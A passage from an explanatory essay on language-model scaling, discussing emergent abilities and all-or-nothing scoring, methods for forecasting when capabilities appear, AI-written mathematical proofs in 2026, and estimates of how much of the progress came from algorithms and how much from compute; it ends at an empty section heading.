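But longer reasoning also caused failures. Five years after the GPT-2 trophy example, much more capable models could still get one plus one wrong. The same researchers told models that they had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With five pieces of distracting text, DeepSeek's R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts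 and 30% of its longest.

Inverse scaling also occurs in ordinary tests. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 standard problems. On 115 of them, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28 percentage points. Larger models did better on 48% of all the problems. Hakim selected the 115 problems by the same gap he then measured, so the selection effect applies here too, and some of them probably favoured the small models by luck.

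Much of the gap also came from long-winded answers. When Hakim told four of the larger models to keep their answers short, their accuracy on these problems rose from 40% to 67%, while three small models lost about 3 points. The larger models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems. The four were unusually prone to rambling, as he notes, so the effect on large models in general is probably smaller.

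In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of small and large models on mathematics problems into types. Within the Qwen family, the most common types made up similar shares of all errors at 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and Llama models showed the same pattern. This gives some support to Marcus's expectation that the same classes of error would persist. But the number of errors fell as the models grew. On one set of harder problems, Qwen's error rate was 58% at 32 billion parameters and 37% at 72 billion.

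Another language model sorted the errors, and if it favoured certain labels, it would have made the families' errors look more alike than they were. The classification does seem to contain useful information, however. When Wu and colleagues showed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen criticisms of smaller Qwen models' mistakes, it averaged 59% across five tests, compared with 56% when they showed it correctly solved examples. A small model's failures may thus be a fair guide to the kinds of mistake a larger model in the same family will make, but not to how often it will make them.

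### Reasoning in December 2026

Retests cannot settle how well models reason, because the questions are easy, old and public. Open problems in mathematics avoid these faults because they are harder and have no known answers to leak. A computer can also check every step of a formal proof, so the result doesn't depend on how lenient a grader is.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes one such result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by almost the same formula. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications is fast for the permanent, because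 the number of steps must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies supplied versions for the proof-checking program Lean.

This proof and that of the Riemann hypothesis, which came the same month, refute the claim that systems descended from GPT-2 cannot reason. A model could not have found either proof by repeating common sequences of words. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that even if each new GPT avoided the blunders of the last, that would not show that GPTs were approaching general intelligence. He was right about lists of blunders, but these theorems were not among the easy questions on such lists.

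It is harder to judge reliability from these records, because lists of failures leave out the successes and announcements of proofs usually leave out the failures. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is unusual because the number of attempts is known. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is an impressive result for open problems, but more than 90% of them produced nothing the company chose to publish. According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which shows that a system able to prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades can still make elementary mistakes.

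Alexander's side of the argument was right on the narrow question. Critics said that certain failures showed the method to be a dead end, and later models built on it got past them. But these results don't test the more specific claim that "it only needs to be bigger", because between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, developers added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning as well as size. GPT-3 answered at once, while The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that another system, built around an unreleased Anthropic model, found its proof on the third day of a run.

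Experiments on PaLM show that prompting a model to reason step by step can fix some failures without changing the model. On the logic task about John's dog, the version with 540 billion parameters still did worse than the version with 1 billion. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, with its reasoning written out, every size of PaLM scored close to 100%. On most of the other tasks, however, this technique reliably helped only models with at least 8 billion parameters. The smallest model often did poorly because it could not produce a useful chain of reasoning.

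Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of computation, so their success fits Sutton's view that general methods succeed by using more of it. It fits less well with the idea that GPT-3 needed only more parameters and text. Alexander himself had thought another paradigm shift was more likely than not, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these additions amount to one. Building Marcus's imagined "GPT-10", a vastly larger GPT-3 with nothing else changed, would directly test whether scale alone is enough, but companies have little reason to build it because adding the newer methods makes a better product.

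## Predicting tasks on which small models score no better than chance

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on Word in Context, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether a particular word means the same thing in both. Guessing gets half the questions right, and with one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better. OpenAI's researchers thought the cause might be the network's design or its training to predict the next word, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without any such change. The version with 62 billion parameters, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, still scored at chance, but the version with 540 billion did clearly better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a failure that more scale removed.

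Nobody could have predicted the later improvement from GPT-3's scores. A design that starts to work at ten times the size and a design that never works can both score 50% at every size tested so far, so those scores give little evidence about which kind of design it is. Researchers can extrapolate a falling loss curve to larger models, but extrapolating a flat line of scores only predicts more scores at chance. Noise also hides small gains. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model whose true accuracy has risen to 53%.

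### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They called these abilities *emergent* and concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In their charts, scores stay close to chance over a wide range of training compute and then rise steeply. GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition below 13 billion parameters, and neither could Google's LaMDA below 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as guessing, while several with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher. Better training text might lower these sizes.

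Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an answer earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

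| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole answer | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | almost none |
| 90% | 35% | almost none |
| 99% | 90% | almost none |

A model that improves from 50% to 60% per step has made real progress, but it will probably still score zero on a 100-question test. Going from 70% to 90% then lifts the score from 3% to 35%, and anyone who looks only at the final answers will see a sudden jump. (In practice the steps aren't independent, since one mistake often leads to another, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones.)

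Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this by asking GPT-3 models of several sizes to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for matching the right answer exactly or only for ranking the right option first. Most of the tasks may have used those two scores anyway, so the rescored arithmetic answers are better evidence.

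### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply. On six of the tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise, and giving partial credit doesn't show this either. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She said the Stanford group had not explained how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

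In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to jumping a hurdle. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but goes from almost never clearing a one-metre hurdle to almost always clearing it in a short time. Anyone who knows about the hurdle can measure the height of the jumps instead. For many real tasks, though, people don't know how to divide the work into steps until somebody has solved it. Clearing the hurdle may also be what matters in practice, because a program that gets 90% of the steps in a bank transfer right isn't much use.

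Changing how a task is scored does not remove every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can change by any amount. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss on its training task fell below a certain point, then improved.

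Sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions are hard to explain with the scoring argument because each answer is a single step. If each question went from wrong to right at a different model size, the total score would rise gradually. A sudden rise requires many questions to change at about the same size. One likely cause is that a model has to learn the format of reading four options and replying with a letter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump on MMLU to learning this format. Until then, a model could know a good deal of history or law and still score no better than chance.

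### How real thresholds can arise

A skill can appear suddenly even while the average loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. In their main experiment, the *k*th most frequently used skill was needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.4, so the last of the 500 skills was needed about 6,000 times less often than the first. Learning that last skill would hardly change the average loss but would completely change the results on questions that need it. After the network has learned *n* skills, the remaining loss, summed over the skills not yet learned, is proportional to 1/*n*^0.4, so each doubling of *n* removes about 24% of it.

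The experiment used 500 small versions of the parity task that Minsky and Papert studied. In each, a network received 100 bits and had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd. As the networks grew, their average loss followed a power law, while they mastered individual tasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. The researchers had built the data to have this structure, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work. They also found that in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, the loss on some words fell abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most words fell at several sizes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with longer training.

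Parity shows why partial learning may not improve a model's score. Someone who knows two of the three bits can only guess whether the sum is odd, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network could likewise be most of the way to a solution and still score 50%. Barak and his colleagues found signs of this in networks learning parity, where the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually while the error hardly changed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up of internal features before networks suddenly mastered a task.

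Language models also learn some skills abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting values. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of the training and then rose sharply. Larger models usually learned the task earlier. Some of the smallest never learned it, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

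The jump coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier words to use for a prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. The tasks were simple and the models were small, so it's unclear how much this explains about the behaviour of large models.

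Reinforcement learning can create a threshold in a different way, because it needs some successes to reward. In a common arrangement, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^64, or 0.6%. If it succeeds once in 20 tries, the chance is 96%.

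These two models may not be very far apart in ability. On a ten-step problem, succeeding once in 10,000 tries takes about 40% accuracy per step, and succeeding once in 20 takes about 74%. Training on successes also makes further successes more likely. If a few rare successes raise the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the model will succeed at least once on 6% of problems, and at one in 100 it will do so on 47%. Someone who tried reinforcement learning only on the weaker model might easily conclude that the method was useless. Easier problems, more attempts or marks for partial solutions would all lower the ability a model needs before the training works.

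### How often task scores follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often performance on a task improves regularly as loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which accuracy was supposed to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Accuracy followed the line closely on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it jumped, fell, rose and fell, varied too noisily, or had no trend.

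Small changes in set-up also altered the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. In another comparison, the researchers used questions about a conversation to test models trained on one of two collections of web text. Which collection seemed better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

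The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for every model in the study. On one test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar, and the trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses.

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss partly because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the problem with multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong one 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model's loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets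 the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers have to predict how both probabilities will change with scale.

### Ways to forecast the rise

The simplest approach is to use loss in place of size, since models trained on the same text tend to perform alike at equal loss. Du and colleagues could therefore describe the threshold at which models start to beat chance on MMLU as a level of loss, and a scaling law can then estimate the compute needed to reach it. But the threshold can't be located this way until someone has trained a model that crosses it.

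Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate the threshold at which models rise above chance, using only models that had not reached it. They found that *fine-tuning* a small model, which means training it further on examples of the task, let it rise above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the threshold further. The researchers measured this shift for various numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. They used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

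On MMLU, the method predicted the threshold using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to cross it. The factor was 3.9 on school mathematics problems, 2.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. A forecast counted as correct if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which is quite generous. By the researchers' own conversion for another family of models, LLaMA 2, a gap of 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion. A forecast could therefore count as correct and still be wrong about the necessary model size by a factor of two or more, although most were closer than required.

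Snell and colleagues used the same conversion to forecast a harder case, the programming problems in the APPS test. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of these problems. The researchers predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, would start to do better. They had no LLaMA 2 model that large to test the prediction on.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers repeatedly, using hundreds of *random seeds*, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error,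 so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

Judging a method by one small run can be misleading. If 10% of runs at that size would succeed, a single run has a 90% chance of failing, but twenty runs have an 88% chance of including at least one success. Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, and most runs still failed at sizes somewhat above that minimum. Repeating runs is expensive, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the whole training for language models, so they reset the last part of a finished model and retrained it 80 times.

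Two groups published more elaborate methods in 2026. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each next word of a good solution written by someone else. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right steps well. The researchers combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had not used to choose the combination. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

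The method also works with models far too small to do the tasks. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model, and they were right about more than 85% of pairs. Choosing equally well by testing the small models directly on the tasks took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. In a third experiment, they used an early part of one model's training to forecast its scores after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. However, the new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and the best choice among the 80 measurements varies from one use to another.

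Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a formula. The network learned from records of other models' training, and it uses the losses on individual words, which an average would hide. Given the first fifth of a new training run, it predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. It was also more accurate than the formula on models of up to 12 billion parameters, larger than any it had learned from.

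These results are hard to compare because the methods forecast different things. Hu's network needs data from the start of the run it is predicting, and it was trained on runs that included the same tasks or similar ones. Patel's rankings show which model or dataset is better, but not when any model will become useful. Only Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a first rise above chance, and they managed it at most about four times ahead in compute. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems a thousand times ahead because small models occasionally solved them. None of these methods has been shown to forecast even ten times ahead on a task where every model still scores at chance.

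### Which failures hide progress

Progress is easiest to find when an answer has parts that people can check separately. A wrong sum may have more correct digits than before, and a program that fails may pass more of its tests. Otherwise, researchers can run the model thousands of times and count rare successes. On multiple-choice tests, they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the right and wrong options, or fine-tune it briefly to find out whether it failed only because it didn't know the answer format. Several runs with different random seeds may reveal whether success depends on the seed.

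*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends several such checks before anyone calls a jump emergent. It also recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, since mixing them can hide smoother changes in each, and suggests looking for progress inside the network. For tasks like parity, progress may be visible only there, but researchers need to know what to look for, and they often learn that only from a network that has already succeeded.

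A falling loss isn't always a sign of hidden progress. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Javier Marín (2025) tested two older model families on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, but accuracy stayed at 19 to 20%, a little below the 25% expected from guessing. Marín took this as evidence of a ceiling in these families and said he did not know whether it applied to others. The flat scores alone are weak evidence of a ceiling, because in the families that Wei and colleagues studied, overall MMLU scores rose only in models larger than these.

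But the falling loss is weak evidence against a ceiling. If Marín measured the loss on the correct option, as his formula suggests, the probability of that option rose from about 4.5% to 12%. A model that knew no mathematics but divided its probability equally among the four options would give the correct one 25%. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from learning to reply with one of the options. A better test would be the correct option's share of the total probability given to all four. If that share rises as the models grow, they are making progress that the scores don't yet show. If it stays at a quarter, researchers have no trend to extrapolate and need some other basis for predicting whether larger models will succeed.

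## How much of the progress came from algorithms and how much from computation

The record of old failures doesn't show how much progress would have come from adding compute alone, because developers changed the networks, the training text and the training methods at the same time.

Several groups have tried to measure what better methods contributed. Their usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

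The gain from a better algorithm can grow with scale, in which case a small experiment may show much less than the full benefit at large scale. Most estimates have been based on a fixed gain, as if a method three times better in a small experiment would also be three times better in a huge one.

### How an advantage grows

Suppose the old method's reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor, falls as *aC*^−*α*, and the new method's as *bC*^−*β*. *C* is compute, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, give the old method an amount *C* and work out the amount *C′* that the new one needs for the same loss:

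- The losses are equal when *aC*^−*α* = *bC′*^−*β*.
- Solving for the new method's compute gives *C′* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(*α*/*β*).
- The gain is *C* divided by *C′*, which comes to (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If the exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is the same at every size. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with *C*, and researchers call the method *scale-dependent*.

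A small difference between the exponents can change which method is better as compute grows. With *α* = 0.04 and *β* = 0.05, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies it by ten. If the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, its gain is 0.5, and most researchers would drop it. With 100,000 times more compute, its gain would be 5, meaning it would need a fifth as much compute as the old one.

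(Researchers can also state the gain for a given amount of the new method's compute. The power is then *β*/*α* − 1, or 0.25 in this example, and the same rise multiplies the gain by about 18. The experimental figures below follow this convention.)

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000, halving it about every eight months. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period.

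That estimate covers everything developers changed but doesn't identify which changes mattered. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They began with *ablations*, in which researchers put back an older version of one component and measure how much worse the system gets. They used a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

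| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each word's position | 1.44 |
| A newer formula inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| A newer timetable for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains did not simply multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives 3.55, but a Transformer with all four older components was only 1.33 times less efficient than one with the newer versions. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in the Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts. Swapping parts one at a time therefore makes each improvement look bigger than it was.

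They measured a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale from the best earlier design to the modern Transformer. They then multiplied this by published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2 for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each word, 3 for better training text, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

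### LSTMs and Transformers

The missing factor might come from gains that grow with scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of Transformers and a series of LSTMs on the same web text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. It reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can refer back to any earlier token in the passage.

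As compute grew, reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be ahead. This is far outside the range of the experiment, so it is only an illustration, but a 1 MIPS computer of the kind Moravec described would need about four months to do 10^13 operations. If the curves are even roughly right, a researcher who had thought of the Transformer in 1985 would have tested it and seen no reason to continue.

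The second scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, which was based on badly adjusted small models, to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this switch from the published scaling laws instead of training models. By their formula, the two rules do about equally well at 10^19 FLOP, a scale small enough that people could easily have checked Kaplan's rule. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer following Kaplan's rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as one following Hoffmann's, and at 10^24 about 18 times as much.

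They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023. (The largest runs used far more.)

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

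The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This is a share of the doublings, because gains multiply instead of adding. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Much of the commentary quotes a total of over 20,000 from an earlier version of the paper, which extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP.

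### How far to trust the extrapolation

All the models in this experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters. By the standard estimate, the largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, so the forecast for 2023 extrapolates over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, and a small error in the slope causes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves at their measured height at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Both 3,360 and 22,000 fall within this range, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is a weak test. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the total in every case.

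Another worry is that the models were tuned too little. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, on short runs, and kept the other settings fixed. Lourie and colleagues needed about 256 combinations of settings per size to get an accurate scaling law. If the larger LSTMs were further from their best settings than the smaller ones, the experiment would understate the LSTM's exponent and exaggerate the Transformer's advantage at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings might narrow the gap. Their Transformer results are more reliable, since Porian and colleagues found similar exponents.

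Several earlier studies found that the choice of network or training algorithm hardly affects the exponent, but one on speech recognition also found that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

The estimate could also be too low, because the experiment counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree badly about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. So there is decent evidence that much of the measured gain depended on scale, though the figure of 88% is much less certain.

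### Progress without new inventions

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a study can measure steady algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger, a study comparing models from those two years would report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

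Estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary modern Transformers.

Historical data can't easily correct for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by assuming that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. Its appendix notes that they may instead raise it more at higher levels of compute. To tell which is right, researchers would need to compare state-of-the-art models at very different levels of compute, but they have built few small models with state-of-the-art methods.

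Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, thinks the core learning method has improved by perhaps a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule. He finds much larger claims hard to believe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years.

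Byrnes suspects that part of such figures is double counting. Suppose a company's chips use 60% of their capacity for useful calculation. The company buys more chips, connecting them causes delays, and that share drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%. They can fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but if the new chips were already counted at 60%, adding the improvement counts it twice. Such improvements are also limited, since no chip can do more than 100% of its rated work.

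Byrnes checks his view against *nanochat*, a project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and matching it seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. His guess at a breakdown that fits this total is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better text. Nanochat learned from a carefully selected collection of educational material, whereas GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit.

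### Better data, and small models that beat large ones

Better data may be the largest missing item. For this reason, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress". Its writer's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate includes improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching models to reason at length, which the LSTM experiments left out.

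The best evidence for fast algorithmic progress comes from newer models that do better with no more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and has roughly a ninth of the parameters, but it scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI uses this comparison to derive an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

Small models can also learn from large ones, which is known as *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The omission doesn't matter to someone who just wants a small model, because BERT already exists. But distillation doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same ability from the start with only 3% of the compute.

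These successes can be reconciled with the finding that small-scale gains have been slight, partly because "small" means different things. The gpt-oss comparison was made at GPT-3's level of compute, more than a million times that of the largest LSTM run. The measures also differ, and carefully chosen text can help a model answer exam questions without making it better at predicting ordinary web pages. A small model of 2026 can also acquire abilities from a large one, so it is good evidence of what fits into a small network, but weaker evidence of what a developer could have achieved with little compute and no large model to learn from.

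*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with less compute catch up with the leaders. Scale-dependent progress favours the leaders but does not change the model's long-run result. But catching up could slow considerably if the leaders keep their best methods and data to themselves.

The figure of tenfold a year is very uncertain, as its author admits. Published estimates, including their margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most of them also assume that all developers at a given time are equally skilled. This can distort the result if the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, and one critic calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one such estimate. Epoch AI also points out that at tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2 six years earlier,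 although the two networks are not very different in design. Better data and scale dependence might each explain part of this gain, but it isn't clear that they explain all of it.

### What researchers would have found with less compute

Algorithms might have improved noticeably even if compute had been held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. A company that expects a hundred times more compute in a few years has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale. If it expected no more, it might put the same effort into getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The algorithms found so far would then partly reflect what researchers chose to look for.

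The same paper considers an extreme case in which algorithms improve capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. In that case, if compute stopped growing, even a much better algorithm would soon stop helping.

Forethought describes scale-dependent methods as pools of possible discoveries, each of which opens when compute reaches a certain level. Methods from the newest pool are easier to notice in larger experiments because their advantage is greater. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM so clearly that somebody would have noticed. But at small scale, a slight advantage over a well-tuned older method can easily disappear.

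If this is right, past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, so we might expect slow progress in future if compute stopped growing. But newer sources of algorithmic progress may be richer than the old ones, in which case the past is a poor guide to whether future progress will be fast or slow. Forethought also concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates implied, while an attempt to restrain algorithms would probably fail if compute kept growing.

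A method's advantage can also shrink as models get larger. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering the training text may be one of them. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that it is best not to filter when there is enough compute. A test at one size can therefore lead researchers to keep a bad idea as easily as to drop a good one. Tests at several sizes are much better because they give some indication of whether the advantage is growing or shrinking.

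### Evidence from inside two companies

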